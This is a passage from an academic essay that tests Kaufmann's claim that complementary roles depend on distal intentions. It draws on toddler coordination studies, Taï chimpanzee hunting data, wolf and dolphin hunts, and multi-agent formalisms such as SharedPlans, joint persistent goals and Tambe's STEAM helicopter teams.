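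The same contrast appears when partners have to make matching choices. Pairs of chimpanzees faced several boxes and got food only if both chose the same one. Some pairs eventually settled on a particular box, but with new partners these animals took just as long to succeed again. Children coordinated quickly and got faster with each new partner. They had apparently learned that they needed to choose the same box as their partner, and that it didn't matter which one. Agreeing early is therefore useful for matching roles too.

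### Do complementary roles come before planning?

The ages in these experiments are a problem for Kaufmann. Two-year-olds coordinate complementary roles with an adult, and in a simple task studied by Celia Brownell and Michael Carriger, they did so with each other. One child worked a spring-loaded handle that brought toys within reach, and the other took them. Pairs succeeded only by accident at 18 months but reliably from 24 months. If children cannot reliably plan a division of labour until they are between three and five, such planning can't be necessary for taking complementary roles.

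Kaufmann could reply that the toddlers didn't divide the labour themselves. Adults had built an apparatus that required two different actions and shown the children both. In most of these tasks an adult also took one role, so the child had only to take the other. On this view, the experimenters' distal intentions structured the activity, as the choreographer's did for the ballet.

As with the ballet, this reply supports only the weaker claim that someone has to plan the roles, and even that looks doubtful. If two toddlers came to a heavy garden gate that swings shut, one might hold it open while the other pulled a cart through. The gate would give them different roles, as the elevator does, although nobody had designed it as a task for two.

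A better reply is that failing to choose the right tool doesn't show that a child has no distal intention. A three-year-old may fully intend to work the apparatus with her friend and not foresee which tool she will need, just as a traveller can intend to go to Boston and forget the ticket. Three-year-olds can plan ahead to some extent when they play alone, so their trouble may lie in fitting a plan to someone else's. If so, the experiments show that children can play complementary roles before they are good at interconnected planning.

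That reply is harder to apply to the youngest children. Most who succeeded at the 2006 tasks did so after a single demonstration and took up their part immediately. They might have had some intention for later, but nothing they did required one. A proximal intention to hold up the cylinder and some understanding of what the adult was about to do would have been enough.

Comparing ages also has limits, because the children and the tasks both differ. Skills other than planning develop late too. In a study by Jennifer Ashley and Tomasello, one child pulled a string to bring a toy to a small door while another held the door open with a lever. Neither child had to choose anything in advance, but children couldn't do this skilfully together until they were over three. They had to time their actions and tell each other what to do, and those skills may improve alongside planning without depending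 on it.

Even so, the toddlers' behaviour is strong evidence against the claim that people need to plan ahead to take different roles. The tool experiment suggests that distal intentions have a narrower function, as they did when Ann and Ben needed both a spanner and a van. A child who starts on the wrong side of the elevator can walk round to the other, but a child who has chosen the wrong tool may be unable to switch.

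## Chimpanzee hunts in the Taï forest: roles with or without a shared plan

In most of the children's tasks, adults had designed an apparatus that needed two different actions. Chimpanzees hunting monkeys in the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire often do different things that together trap a monkey, although nobody has set up the hunt for them and they have no language in which to agree on a plan. These hunts are Kaufmann's main example of cooperation that depends on distal intentions. Other researchers think each chimpanzee is just trying to catch a monkey for himself.

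### Four roles

The chimpanzees mainly hunt red colobus monkeys, which spend most of their time 40 to 50 metres up in the tallest trees. A chimpanzee weighs four to five times as much as an adult colobus, so a monkey can escape onto a branch that is too thin to hold its pursuer. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied the Taï chimpanzees for decades, identified four roles in these hunts: driver, blocker, chaser and ambusher. Boesch (2002), in *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees*, describes a complete hunt roughly as follows:

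1. The chimpanzees approach silently on the ground and look for monkeys low in the trees.
2. One of them, the driver, slowly climbs to about five metres. When the monkeys notice him, he rushes up and they flee. He follows them and keeps them moving in one direction, without trying to catch one.
3. The others follow on the ground. If some of the monkeys turn aside, a blocker climbs a tree to close off their route.
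4. Chasers pursue the monkeys at speed and usually try to separate one or a few from the rest, often a mother with her baby.
5. An ambusher runs ahead, climbs a tree that the monkeys haven't reached yet and hides. When they arrive, he forces them back towards the chasers or down into the lower canopy, where chimpanzees move faster than colobus monkeys.

The hunters may catch a monkey at any stage. Boesch's team recorded 1,402 moves by 13 males in 248 hunts between 1987 and 1995. About 40% of the moves were driving, 27% chasing and 21% ambushing, leaving about 12% for blocking. Every male played all four roles at some time, and some played several in a single hunt. The males often changed roles as a hunt developed, whereas Kaufmann writes that a hunt can succeed as long as each participant "remains loyal to his role".

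Boesch classifies group hunts on a scale that he published with Hedwige Boesch in 1989:

- Similarity: the hunters do similar things to the same prey, without fitting their actions together in time or space.
- Synchrony: they also match their timing, for example by starting together.
- Coordination: they match both their timing and their positions, for example by approaching from different directions.
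- Collaboration: they play different roles that complement each other.

Of 326 hunts at Taï, 274 involved a group, and Boesch classified 211 of these (77%) as collaboration. He also describes this as 77% of all hunts, but the share is 65% when the 52 solitary hunts are included. He classified each hunt by the highest level of cooperation that observers saw, so a hunt could count as collaboration even if the chimpanzees divided the work only briefly.

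The scale describes what hunters do, so a group can reach the top of it without a shared plan. Boesch argues that hunters can play different roles only if each takes account of what the others are doing. But a hunter could do this in the way a pedestrian takes account of the people around him, without sharing a plan with them.

Chimpanzees elsewhere divide the work much less. At Gombe in Tanzania, 31 of 86 hunts involved a group and only 6 of those were collaborative. At Mahale, also in Tanzania, 37 of 51 hunts involved a group but none were collaborative. Boesch thinks the forest explains much of the difference. The trees at Gombe are only about 15 metres high, and a lone hunter there succeeds in about half of its attempts, in under four minutes. The continuous high canopy at Taï gives monkeys more escape routes for hunters to block. The Mahale figures come from a small sample, but they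 suggest that hunting in a group doesn't produce complementary roles unless the task requires them, as it did when Ann and Ben had only one ladder.

### Twenty years of practice

A driver only has to follow the monkeys, but an ambusher has to predict where they will go and when. Boesch distinguishes three levels of anticipation. In a half anticipation, the hunter picks a tree but waits at its foot until the monkeys arrive. In a full anticipation, he climbs it before they get there. In a double anticipation, he also predicts how another hunter's next move will change the monkeys' route.

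Males start hunting at about ten and mostly drive. They take another twenty years to master the hardest roles, and only males over thirty regularly made full anticipations. The observers recorded 262 anticipations, about a third of them full. There were only four cases in which the hunter chose a tree that the monkeys could not or did not reach. The observers saw only eight double anticipations, five of them by a male called Brutus, though they may have missed others.

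This is impressive evidence that experienced hunters understand how monkeys and other chimpanzees behave, but weaker evidence that the hunters share a plan. An experienced taxi driver may be very good at predicting what other drivers will do without sharing a plan with them.

### Who gets the meat

Boesch also measured how long each chimpanzee spent eating after a successful hunt. He classed hunters who caught a monkey only as captors, whatever role they had played in the hunt.

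| Part in the hunt | Average time eating (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Bystander | 28 |
| Driver or chaser | 24 |
| Ambusher who made a half anticipation | 27 |
| Ambusher who anticipated more fully | 45 to 54 |
| Captor | 59 |

Kaufmann says that chimpanzees who work harder and take greater risks get more meat. Boesch found, more specifically, that hunters got more meat for making a capture or a well-judged ambush. Hunting for longer did not bring more meat, and drivers and chasers who caught nothing ate no more than bystanders.

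Boesch thinks the group keeps track of who did what and rewards the decisive roles. He argues that being nearest to the meat doesn't explain the ambushers' share, since a captor's call draws most of the chimpanzees within earshot and they are too excited to eat much in the first few minutes. If he is right, the reward gives skilled hunters a reason to join the next hunt, whether or not they plan it together.

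### Searching before the hunt

Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, followed two other groups at Taï between 2013 and 2015. They saw 143 hunts, of which 80 succeeded. Chimpanzees hunting alone succeeded 16% of the time and those hunting together 61%, and success rose with the number of hunters.

Hunters were also more likely than bystanders to get meat. Excluding the animals that caught the monkey, 97% of hunters who begged for meat received some, compared with 70% of bystanders. Hunters begged for no longer than bystanders and harassed the meat's owner about as often, so pestering does not explain the difference. Samuni and colleagues conclude that the hunts are cooperative, in the sense that taking part makes a hunt more likely to succeed and hunters benefit more than bystanders. They did not record who played which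 role or test whether the hunters coordinated their movements.

Their most important finding for Kaufmann's argument is that the chimpanzees went on what the researchers call a hunt patrol before about 54% of the hunts. On these patrols they travelled slowly and close together, scanned the treetops and rarely called or fed. The patrols lasted a little over an hour on average, and the longest took almost five hours.

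Chimpanzees caught a monkey on 85% of days with a patrol and 47% of days without one. Patrols were still associated with greater success after the researchers accounted for the number of hunters. If the first hunt failed, the chimpanzees tried again on 86% of patrol days but only 10% of other days. Samuni and colleagues suggest that the patrols may involve planning. Hunger alone seems unlikely to explain them, because the chimpanzees pass many trees where they could feed. However, the patrols may not cause the higher success, since chimpanzees that are especially keen to hunt may both search longer and try harder.

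The researchers also found more of the hormone oxytocin in urine after patrols and hunts than after quiet periods. This may be related to the motivation to act together, but we can't infer the animals' intentions from a hormone level.

### Kaufmann's argument

Kaufmann gives the example of a chimpanzee that anticipates, before a hunt begins, that it will drive prey towards another member of the group. Her argument that the Taï hunters have such intentions runs roughly as follows:

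1. We can infer from the chimpanzees' behaviour that they plan, so they can form distal intentions.
2. They coordinate their actions over time, so they can share intentions in Bratman's sense: each has his own distal intentions, and their sub-plans mesh.
3. These intentions don't need conceptual content, so animals without language can have them.

She concludes that the hunters form a "hunting team", a simple social entity that exists because of its members' connected intentions.

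#### Do the hunters have distal intentions?

Not all planning involves a distal intention. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) follows Bratman in defining an intention as a plan of action that an organism chooses in pursuit of a goal. Someone who wants to open a box may choose to use a key and put it in the lock at once. A chaser may choose a route through the branches and set off immediately.

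An ambusher is a better candidate for having a distal intention. When he climbs a tree and hides, he seems settled on rushing out later, much as a cook may be settled on putting the pasta on in ten minutes. His intention is distal even though he formed it during the hunt and may have had it for only a minute or two.

Patrols suggest longer-lasting intentions. A chimpanzee that walks past food for an hour while looking for monkeys, and keeps looking after a failed hunt, behaves as if it has settled on hunting. A strong and lasting desire for meat could also explain this. To rule that out, we would need evidence that the chimpanzees treat the question of what to do as closed, for instance by ignoring an equally attractive food they come across on the way.

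Even if chimpanzees on patrol have settled on hunting, they can hardly have settled who will do what, because they don't yet know where the monkeys will be or which way they will flee. A patrol is therefore some evidence for a distal intention to hunt, but not for a distal intention to drive or to ambush. Kaufmann needs the second kind of intention to explain how the roles fit together in terms of distal intentions.

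#### Do their sub-plans mesh?

Bratman argues from shared intentions to coordination, and this step goes the other way. Strangers on Fifth Avenue coordinate too, without sharing an intention.

Kaufmann also connects Bratman's theory with four abilities that, according to Boesch and Hedwige Boesch-Achermann, keep cooperation in hunting stable: chimpanzees recognise one another, remember what others have recently done, value some actions more than others and enforce those values. She thinks, for example, that remembering recent actions supports the ability to act over an extended time. But these abilities mainly explain why a chimpanzee might share meat with a good hunter. A chimpanzee that remembers Brutus laying an ambush this morning need not intend that he lay another this afternoon while it drives the prey.

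Kaufmann says the hunters take their roles "on the basis of the current position of each chimpanzee" relative to the prey. If so, it's hard to see what a prior plan of roles would add. She could reply that a plan can leave roles open and still guide the hunters. She quotes Boesch's 2005 comparison of the hunters to a football team, whose players react to the situation while keeping the team's goal in mind. A team may have agreed beforehand, for instance, that whoever is nearest goes for the ball.

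That reply is coherent, but footballers can agree on such a rule in the changing room, whereas we have no evidence that chimpanzees adopt one together before a hunt. If each hunter just sees a gap and fills it, his position explains his role without any rule.

#### Can they have such intentions without concepts?

Kaufmann's claim about content answers the objection that a chimpanzee couldn't have a plan because it has no language. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that thinking depends on language, while Searle allowed that animals can have concepts without it. Kaufmann takes a position between them, accepting that conceptual thought requires language but denying that all planning requires conceptual thought.

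Kaufmann uses a standard definition, on which a mental state has conceptual content if a creature can be in it only by mastering the concepts we would use to specify what the state is about. Otherwise, its content is non-conceptual. An ambusher might find one tree similar to others where monkeys have fled before, compare it with a second tree and choose it. He could do this without the concept of an escape route, and without judging it true that the monkeys will come. He would still have to combine several steps, such as running ahead, climbing and waiting, so she requires a plan's content to have parts that the animal can put together.

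This may work for one hunter's plan, but Kaufmann also says that the hunters attribute distal intentions to each other, which seems harder to do without some concept of an intention. She cites experiments in which apes seem to anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, but anticipating someone's next action is less demanding than attributing a plan to them.

Kaufmann could say that the hunters only need to keep track of each other's goals. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Joshua Shepherd describe an argument by Butterfill and Pacherie that creatures with this ability could act jointly in some ways, even if they could not attribute mental states to anyone. That would make the hunts easier to explain, but the explanation would not involve the attribution of distal intentions, on which Kaufmann's argument depends.

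If the claim about content is correct, chimpanzees could have distal intentions, but it doesn't follow that they do. The same is true if Searle is right and they have concepts after all. Evidence for whether they actually have distal intentions has to come from their behaviour.

Kaufmann also holds that a hunting team exists only while its members are hunting, unlike a football team, which still exists between matches. This is in tension with the idea that intentions formed in advance bind the team together. If the chimpanzees on patrol already shared an intention to hunt, the team would seem to exist before the hunt began.

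### Taking the best place left

In *Cooperation and human cognition*, Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that the hunters have neither a prior plan nor a shared goal. On their view, each chimpanzee takes whatever position around the monkeys is still free and chases them from there. The chimpanzees gradually surround the monkeys, although none of them set out to do so.

Suppose three chimpanzees are under a tree with monkeys in it. The first climbs the tree, and the monkeys flee east. The second can't overtake the first, so his best chance is to run east along the ground and climb a tree ahead of the monkeys. The third sees that the monkeys may turn north when they meet the second, so he goes north. An observer could call them a driver, an ambusher and a blocker, yet each has only chosen the place where he is most likely to catch a monkey, given where the others are.

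This explanation fits much of what Boesch observed. Hunters would change roles within a hunt because the best free position keeps changing. The explanation also allows for double anticipation, since a hunter can predict and exploit another's next move without caring whether the other succeeds. In his 2022 article, Tomasello accepts that hunters take account of each other's actions and even intentions, but he denies that they arrange a joint goal before they start.

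The driver is harder to explain. Boesch describes him as following the monkeys without trying to catch one, and drivers who don't make a capture get no more meat than bystanders. Yet driving is the most common role, which would be surprising if every hunter took the position that gave him the best chance of a capture.

The opportunist explanation could account for apparent driving in several ways. Young males do much of the driving, and they may be too inexperienced to do anything that would gain them more. A driver may also hope to become a chaser or ambusher later in the same hunt. Observers on the ground may have mistaken a slow pursuit for deliberate driving, since they had to judge whether a chimpanzee high in the trees was trying to catch a monkey. Still, the opportunist explanation would be hard to defend if careful observers saw skilled males regularly pass up a good chance of a capture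 in order to drive.

In *Hunting roles in chimpanzees?*, Albiach-Serrano (2024) explains why observation in the forest has not settled whether the hunters share a plan. If several chimpanzees each chase the same monkey and avoid obstacles, including one another, a human observer may see a team with four roles. When two animals pursue one moving target, it is difficult to tell whether they are responding to each other or only to the target. She concludes that learned coordination may be enough to explain the hunts, but that we can't rule out collaboration based on understanding each other's intentions.

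According to Kaufmann, the philosopher Olle Blomberg (2015) rejects the choice between full collaboration and mere coordination, and thinks that chimpanzees can coordinate towards a common goal even if their intentions remain individualistic. Kaufmann regards this as support for her view, because she too explains the hunt by individual intentions. But Blomberg's position doesn't require the hunters to form those intentions in advance. It is also compatible with the view that the common goal only forms once the monkeys are in sight.

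### Chimpanzees with a partner in captivity

Experiments can show whether chimpanzees have the abilities that a shared plan would require. In a 2013 experiment by Melis and Tomasello, chimpanzees had to hand a partner the right tool. They chose correctly in 73% of attempts, according to Live Science's *Chimps Trade Tools To Help Out Pals*. Some began passing tools sooner than others, but once they had passed one, they did so in 97% of later trials, and the pairs got their grapes in 86%.

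This suggests that a chimpanzee can know what its partner has to do, even when the two have different roles. But the result may not hold for all chimpanzees. In *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, none of the six chimpanzees that could help in a cooperative task passed a tool, although doing so would have gained them food. Female bonobos did pass tools, but they seemed to offer them at random until their partner had the right one.

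Other experiments suggest that chimpanzees can prepare for a joint task. When they needed help pulling in food, they opened a door to let another chimpanzee in, and they preferred the one who had worked better with them before. Opening the door looks like a small piece of planning, since it prepares for something the two animals will do later. Albiach-Serrano warns that the design of such experiments may partly explain their results. The chimpanzee may also be treating its partner much as it would treat a useful tool.

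Chimpanzees usually need practice before they coordinate. In one task, two chimpanzees had to pull opposite ends of a rope at once, because the rope came loose if only one pulled, and they didn't do this spontaneously. In another, an adult and a juvenile learned to pull two levers together, and the adult learned to wait until the juvenile pulled. Wild hunters also improve with age, so Albiach-Serrano thinks similar learning could explain their coordination.

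Researchers have also tested whether chimpanzees understand both roles in a task. In a 1992 study by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, a chimpanzee and a person played a game in which one indicated where food was and the other pulled it within reach. When they switched, some of the chimpanzees seemed to take over the new role quickly. Moll and Tomasello doubt this, pointing out that one of the successful animals had long experience of people and had probably already learned to understand human gestures. The chimpanzees that switched to indicating the food may only have turned towards it, leaving the person to work out where it was.

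Chimpanzees do very little to settle a joint choice in advance. In an experiment that Tomasello describes, a pair had to work together on one of two tasks in adjacent rooms. The dominant animal preferred the task with unequal rewards, because it could take the larger reward, while the subordinate preferred the task with equal rewards. Often one stood in the doorway and stared at the other, but neither gestured or called to persuade its partner. Ann and Ben, by contrast, could bargain about who would take the lower end of the table.

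Kaufmann also relies on a 2021 study by Raphaela Heesen and colleagues, which she takes to show that chimpanzees have joint commitments when they cooperate. That would be evidence that they see a shared activity as more than a chance to get something for themselves. Tomasello would also want signs of obligation, such as the protests children make when a partner breaks an agreement. Even a commitment that met his standard could begin when the activity does, so it would not show that hunters plan their roles.

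Duguid and Melis (2020), in *How animals collaborate*, find no evidence of shared intentionality in nonhuman animals, but they think chimpanzees can understand a partner's causal role. A hunter with that understanding could know that the monkeys are coming his way because another chimpanzee is driving them. He could use this knowledge as a member of a team or as an opportunist.

### Wolves and dolphins

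Downes, Forber and Shepherd use wolves and dolphins, which also hunt in groups, to argue against a sharp line between human joint agency and everything else. They compare joint agency with what they call opportunistic recruitment, in which animals join a hunt only to improve their own chances of eating. The evidence for joint agency would be that animals recognise one another, take different roles, respond flexibly to each other and the prey, and communicate in ways that direct the hunt.

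In Yellowstone National Park, a lone wolf can sometimes kill an elk. Success rises with group size up to about four wolves, then tends to fall slightly, apparently because some wolves leave the work to others. This looks opportunistic, since the wolves contribute when it makes a difference to them and otherwise hold back.

Bison are much more dangerous than elk, and the researchers never saw a lone wolf kill one. Hunting success rose with group size up to eleven wolves and then levelled off. Groups of four or fewer were about half as likely to start pursuing bison as they were to start pursuing elk. In one filmed hunt, the wolves surrounded a group of bison and took turns harassing them for several minutes, until a calf panicked and ran. Downes, Forber and Shepherd see at least some elements of joint agency here.

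The bison hunts are a useful comparison with Taï because the wolves depend heavily on each other even though they seem to do much the same thing. The numbers are consistent with the wolves cooperating in matching roles, but also with each wolf holding back for selfish reasons until there are enough others, because it wants to eat and knows that a small pack will fail.

Spinner dolphins off Hawaii coordinate in groups of 16 to 28. They form a line, push fish together and close into a circle. Pairs from opposite sides then take turns darting in to feed. The researchers found no sign of cheating, but they inferred the dolphins' positions from sonar and could not tell whether the dolphins' clicks were signals to each other.

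Bottlenose dolphins off the Florida Keys divide the work more clearly. One dolphin, the driver, herds fish towards a line of others, the barrier, who catch the fish as they leap into the air. Before the hunt begins, the driver whistles differently than at other times. During the hunt, only the driver uses echolocation clicks.

The whistle comes before the dolphins have to play their different roles, so it might signal which dolphin will drive, which would make it a very short agreement about roles. But it might also just attract other dolphins or express eagerness to hunt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could check whether dolphins take their places in the barrier after hearing the whistle but before they can see or hear the driver move.

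Downes, Forber and Shepherd conclude that joint agency comes in degrees and draws on several abilities, such as tracking partners, following their gaze, remembering and communicating. They also note that even bacteria can solve some cooperation problems, so we can infer little about the minds involved from successful cooperation alone.

Their argument makes it less important to decide whether the Taï hunts count as "true" joint action, but it doesn't make Kaufmann's claim any easier to defend. If animals can coordinate their actions using many different abilities, forming distal intentions is only one of them, and a complicated hunt may not need it. Those who deny that the hunters share any goal also can't assume that an animal without human-like plans must be acting purely for itself.

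### How to tell a plan from opportunism

Better observations could test separately whether the hunters share a goal and whether they settle their roles in advance. A hunter who gives up a good chance of catching a monkey to help another hunter would be evidence of a shared goal, even if he decided to do so on the spot. Evidence of a prior plan has to come from what the hunters do before the monkeys' movements make one role more attractive than another.

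| What to observe | What opportunism predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hunter could either drive or take a free place with a better chance of a capture | He takes the better place | He drives, and another hunter makes the capture |
| The driver drops out | The others move only if this improves their own chances | One of them leaves a better place to drive |
| The chimpanzees spread out before the monkeys flee | Each heads for the most promising place near him | Some pass a promising place to reach one that fits a particular partner's later move |

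Only the last row bears directly on whether the hunters had a prior plan. Researchers would need to follow all the hunters at once, perhaps with several cameras, and record where each was before the first one climbed. They could then test whether a hunter's position and experience predict its role. If so, a prior plan adds nothing to the explanation. If the same male takes different roles from the same starting place depending on who was with him on patrol, a prior plan becomes more plausible, although he might also have learned which companions he can rely on to drive.

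Age would complicate the comparison because older males ambush more often. The same animals could end up in the same roles without any arrangement, each doing what he is good at. Hunts in which two skilled ambushers are present and one of them drives would be the most informative. If the two had settled their roles beforehand, the driver should prepare to drive even when he starts closer to the best ambush spot.

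An experiment could control more of this. Two chimpanzees would first learn that one of them has to push food along a channel while the other catches it at the far end, and that they can share it afterwards. They would then enter separate compartments before the food appeared, and could not change places. If both had learned both roles, opportunists should both want the catching end. If the chimpanzees regularly took opposite ends instead, and changed ends when they had new partners with different skills, they would be choosing roles for a task that had not started. Researchers could then lengthen the wait between choosing a compartment and seeing the food, from a few seconds to the hour or so that a patrol usually lasts.

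## Software agents built to hold shared plans

Researchers can write a plan into a program, read it at any moment, and remove it to see what happens, whereas they can't look inside a chimpanzee to see whether, before the hunt began, it intended to drive the monkeys. Computer scientists call such programs agents, and describe them as having beliefs and intentions because of what certain internal states do. For example, an agent "intends" to buy flour if one of its states makes it look for ways to get flour and reject plans that would prevent this.

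### A dinner written out in logic

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, the computer scientists Grosz and Kraus (1996) define a "SharedPlan" by what the members of a group must believe and intend. They wrote the definition as a specification for agent designers and don't claim to fully describe human collaboration.

A SharedPlan needs a recipe, a set of steps that together amount to doing the whole activity. In the main example, it is five o'clock and Kate and Dan have a plan to cook dinner for two friends that evening. Kate will make an appetizer from 7:00 to 7:30, Dan will make lasagna from 7:30 to 8:00, and they will make the dessert together from 8:00 to 9:00.

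The plan contains two kinds of intention. Kate *intends to* make the appetizer. An agent can intend to do only its own actions, and it must believe it can do them and must work out how. Kate also *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. This intention is about a state of affairs and doesn't directly commit her to finding a way to bring it about.

The logic records both when an agent holds an intention and when the agent is to act on it. A program could therefore store a distal intention, such as Kate's intention at five o'clock to start cooking at seven. But the definitions don't set a minimum gap between the two times, so Kate and Dan could also form their plan just before they start.

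The main clauses of the definition, with Grosz and Kraus's numbering, apply to the dinner as follows:

| Clause | Kate and Dan's dinner | What the clause contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each intends that they make dinner together | Commitment to the whole dinner |
| 1 | They both know that they have agreed on the three dishes | A common recipe |
| 2a1 | Kate intends to make the appetizer, Dan intends to make the lasagna, and both know this | A division of labour |
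| 2a3 | Each has a complete plan for their own dish, and the other knows that there is one | Reliance on a partner without knowing all the details |
| 2a4 | Each intends that the other be able to make their dish | Plans that fit together, and help |

The dessert needs a smaller SharedPlan of its own, with a recipe that both of them know.

Clause 2a1 records who does what, but not how Kate and Dan decided this. Grosz and Kraus leave the choice of a procedure for deciding to the designer. As in Bratman's account, the roles don't have to differ. Whether they do depends on the recipe.

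Under clause 2a4, Kate intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This prevents her from using the only lasagna pan for her appetizer, because the logic doesn't allow an agent to hold intentions that it believes conflict. If she intended only that they make dinner, she could take the pan and expect Dan to make spaghetti instead.

The same clause produces help when Grosz and Kraus combine it with three further rules:

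- If an agent intends that something be the case, doesn't believe that it is, and believes it can bring it about, the agent will consider doing so. If Dan may not be able to cook because he has to collect his child from child care, Kate will consider collecting the child.
- An agent will also consider enabling someone else to help. Kate might phone a friend who could collect the child.
- An agent will consider helping a partner if this sufficiently reduces its own cost of the joint activity. Dan is already chopping onions for his sauce, so he might chop one for Kate too.

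In each case, the agent only considers helping, and then weighs this against its other intentions.

Agents can avoid only the conflicts they know about. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all in her appetizer. Partners could prevent this by telling each other every detail of their plans, but Grosz and Kraus think that would take far too much communication.

### Partial plans and hired help

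Kate and Dan's plan is full, because each step has someone who has committed to it and knows how to carry it out. Most groups have only a partial plan much of the time. They may not have found a complete recipe, worked out all the steps or decided who will do them. According to Grosz and Kraus, they still have a SharedPlan if they also have a full plan for completing the partial one. For example, Kate and Dan might have agreed only to cook together and to settle the menu by phone at six.

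When nobody has taken on a step, every member considers committing to the goal that someone in the group will do it. Once they adopt this goal, each has to consider doing the step or persuading someone else to do it. This is the best support in the formalism for Kaufmann's claim about roles. The shared plan makes an unfilled role everyone's concern, though it doesn't create the different steps.

The formalism also allows complementary roles without a shared plan. Dan might ask Tony to make the noodles for the lasagna in exchange for an evening of child care. They have then arranged complementary contributions in advance, and each depends on the other to keep the bargain. Dan is committed to the meal and intends that Tony be able to make the noodles, but Tony doesn't have to intend that the lasagna or the dinner succeed.

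### How close the formalism comes to Bratman

Grosz and Kraus claim that agents built to their specification will have the three features of shared cooperative activity that Bratman listed in 1992. Clause 0 provides the commitment to the joint activity, and clause 2a4 and the rules about help provide the commitment to mutual support. The agents are also responsive to each other in that they revise their plans when a step fails.

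Grosz and Kraus leave continual monitoring of a partner's actions outside the scope of their paper. Their definitions cover who will make the lasagna but not how two cooks move around each other at the stove, so the definitions only partly meet the requirement of mutual responsiveness.

The agents' help also has a different source from Ann's help with Ben's luggage, which Bratman derives from means-end coherence. Grosz and Kraus don't apply that norm directly to intentions-that, but write separate rules that lead agents to help. Agents that follow these rules will consider helping, but this doesn't show whether the ability to plan would be enough to produce help without the rules.

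Bratman also requires each person to intend that the activity come about partly through the other's intention. Kate knows that Dan intends to make the lasagna, but her intention that they make dinner doesn't include this condition, so she might be using a threat to keep him from changing his mind. The formalism therefore captures most of the planning that Bratman describes but does less to rule out coercion.

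### Driving in convoy

Suppose Dan realises at six o'clock that he can't make the lasagna. If he still intends that he and Kate make dinner, he has a reason to tell her, because she could help or change the menu. If he has given up on the dinner, Grosz and Kraus's definitions don't require him to tell her, and he will consider it only if he has another reason, such as wanting to cook with her again.

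In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) make the duty to tell one's partner part of the commitment. They compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Two strangers driving one behind the other on the same road may coordinate by obeying the same signs, but they aren't a team. In the convoy, one driver leads another until the second knows the way home.

Levesque and colleagues first suppose that Ann and Ben have only individual intentions. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. The convoy can still fall apart in several ways:

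- Ann realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives. She can no longer intend to lead him there, so she drives off without a word.
- Ben recognises the road and now knows his way home. His goal is fulfilled, so he pulls over to enjoy the view, while Ann wonders what has happened.
- Ben pulls over because his car has broken down. Ann wrongly concludes that he knows the way and drives on.
- Ann would stop if Ben did, but Ben doesn't know this. He is afraid to pull over in case she misunderstands.

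In the last two cases, both drivers may be as considerate as possible, but each still has to guess why the other has done something and what the other will guess.

To solve this, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal. Ann and Ben have one if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that they haven't yet completed the convoy. A belief is mutual if both have it, both believe that both have it, and so on.
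2. They mutually believe that both want to complete it.
3. They mutually believe that each will keep it as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that they have completed it, that it is impossible, or that their reason for it no longer holds.

Ann has the convoy as a weak goal if she still wants to complete it, or if she has privately discovered that it is complete or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed. The definition uses this weaker kind of goal because one partner can learn something before the other does. If Ann finds out that she can't lead Ben home, she has to stop trying, but she then has the goal of telling him.

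With a joint persistent goal, Ben signals when he knows the way, and until then Ann assumes he is following. Neither has to abandon the convoy just because they suspect the other has. A joint intention also commits them to doing the activity together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

This duty resembles Gilbert's requirement that partners not withdraw on their own, but it is weaker because Ann may abandon an impossible convoy without Ben's agreement as long as she sets out to tell him. The theory also describes a goal she will have but does not explain why Ben would be entitled to complain if she broke her commitment.

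Like a SharedPlan, a joint persistent goal doesn't require different roles or a decision made long in advance. It mainly keeps partners' activities connected once one of them learns something the other doesn't know.

The theory makes the strong assumption that partners can always bring about the mutual belief eventually. If Ben loses sight of Ann and his phone is dead, he may want to tell her that he knows the way but be unable to. The theory also applies only when the partners trust each other. If Ben suspects that Ann doesn't share the goal, they don't have a joint commitment, even if she thinks they do.

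### Helicopter pilots with and without team commitments

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes programs that had to work as a team without an explicit model of teamwork. The programs flew up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator. In a typical mission, the helicopters flew to a holding point, where the rest waited while one or two scouted ahead. After the scouts reported back, the others moved forward to attack.

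In the first version, each program had a hierarchy of plans for its own pilot's activities. The programmers added specific rules for coordination, such as one requiring a scout to report when it had finished. This worked with two or three pilots, but as the teams and missions grew, the pilots began to fail in unexpected ways. Tambe lists nine examples from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996.

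Tambe then built STEAM, a general set of rules for teamwork based mainly on joint intentions. Each program now also represented what the team was doing, such as waiting while the scouts checked the battle position. It stored who was taking part and what would make the activity complete, impossible or irrelevant. The pilots confirmed their commitment before starting a team activity and told one another when it was over, unless the message wasn't worth sending. Tambe also took ideas from SharedPlans about how to build a plan step by step and how to handle unassigned tasks.

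| Breakdown in the first version | What changed with STEAM |
|---|---|
| The commander stopped fighting and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position | The commander first makes sure that everyone knows the fight is over |
| One pilot processed its orders early and set off alone | The pilots establish a joint commitment before they start the mission |
| The only scout crashed, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The others recognise that the task has become impossible and return to base |
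| The orders didn't assign anyone to scout, and the company waited indefinitely | The company detects the gap, and some of the remaining pilots take over as scouts |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned a needless detour | The pilot tells them that they no longer need the detour |

The first version is a problem for the idea that distal intentions and complementary roles are enough for structured cooperation. The pilots had distal intentions, because they had orders before they took off, and complementary roles, because scouting and waiting are different tasks that depend on each other. When the scout crashed, the others kept waiting, as planned. They needed a way to notice that waiting no longer made sense without the scout.

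The case of the unassigned scout is more favourable to Kaufmann. The pilots' commitment to the team's task led some of them to take on a role that nobody had given them. But the commitment did not create the role, because the programmers had specified that the task needed both scouts and pilots who waited.

Tambe reports that in test runs of the attack mission, STEAM avoided almost all of the nine earlier failures. It only partly solved one, in which two companies had accidentally used the same radio channel and the interference had blocked a commander's first message. With STEAM, the leader repeats a message if nobody answers in time, but repetition can't guarantee mutual belief when any message or reply may be lost.

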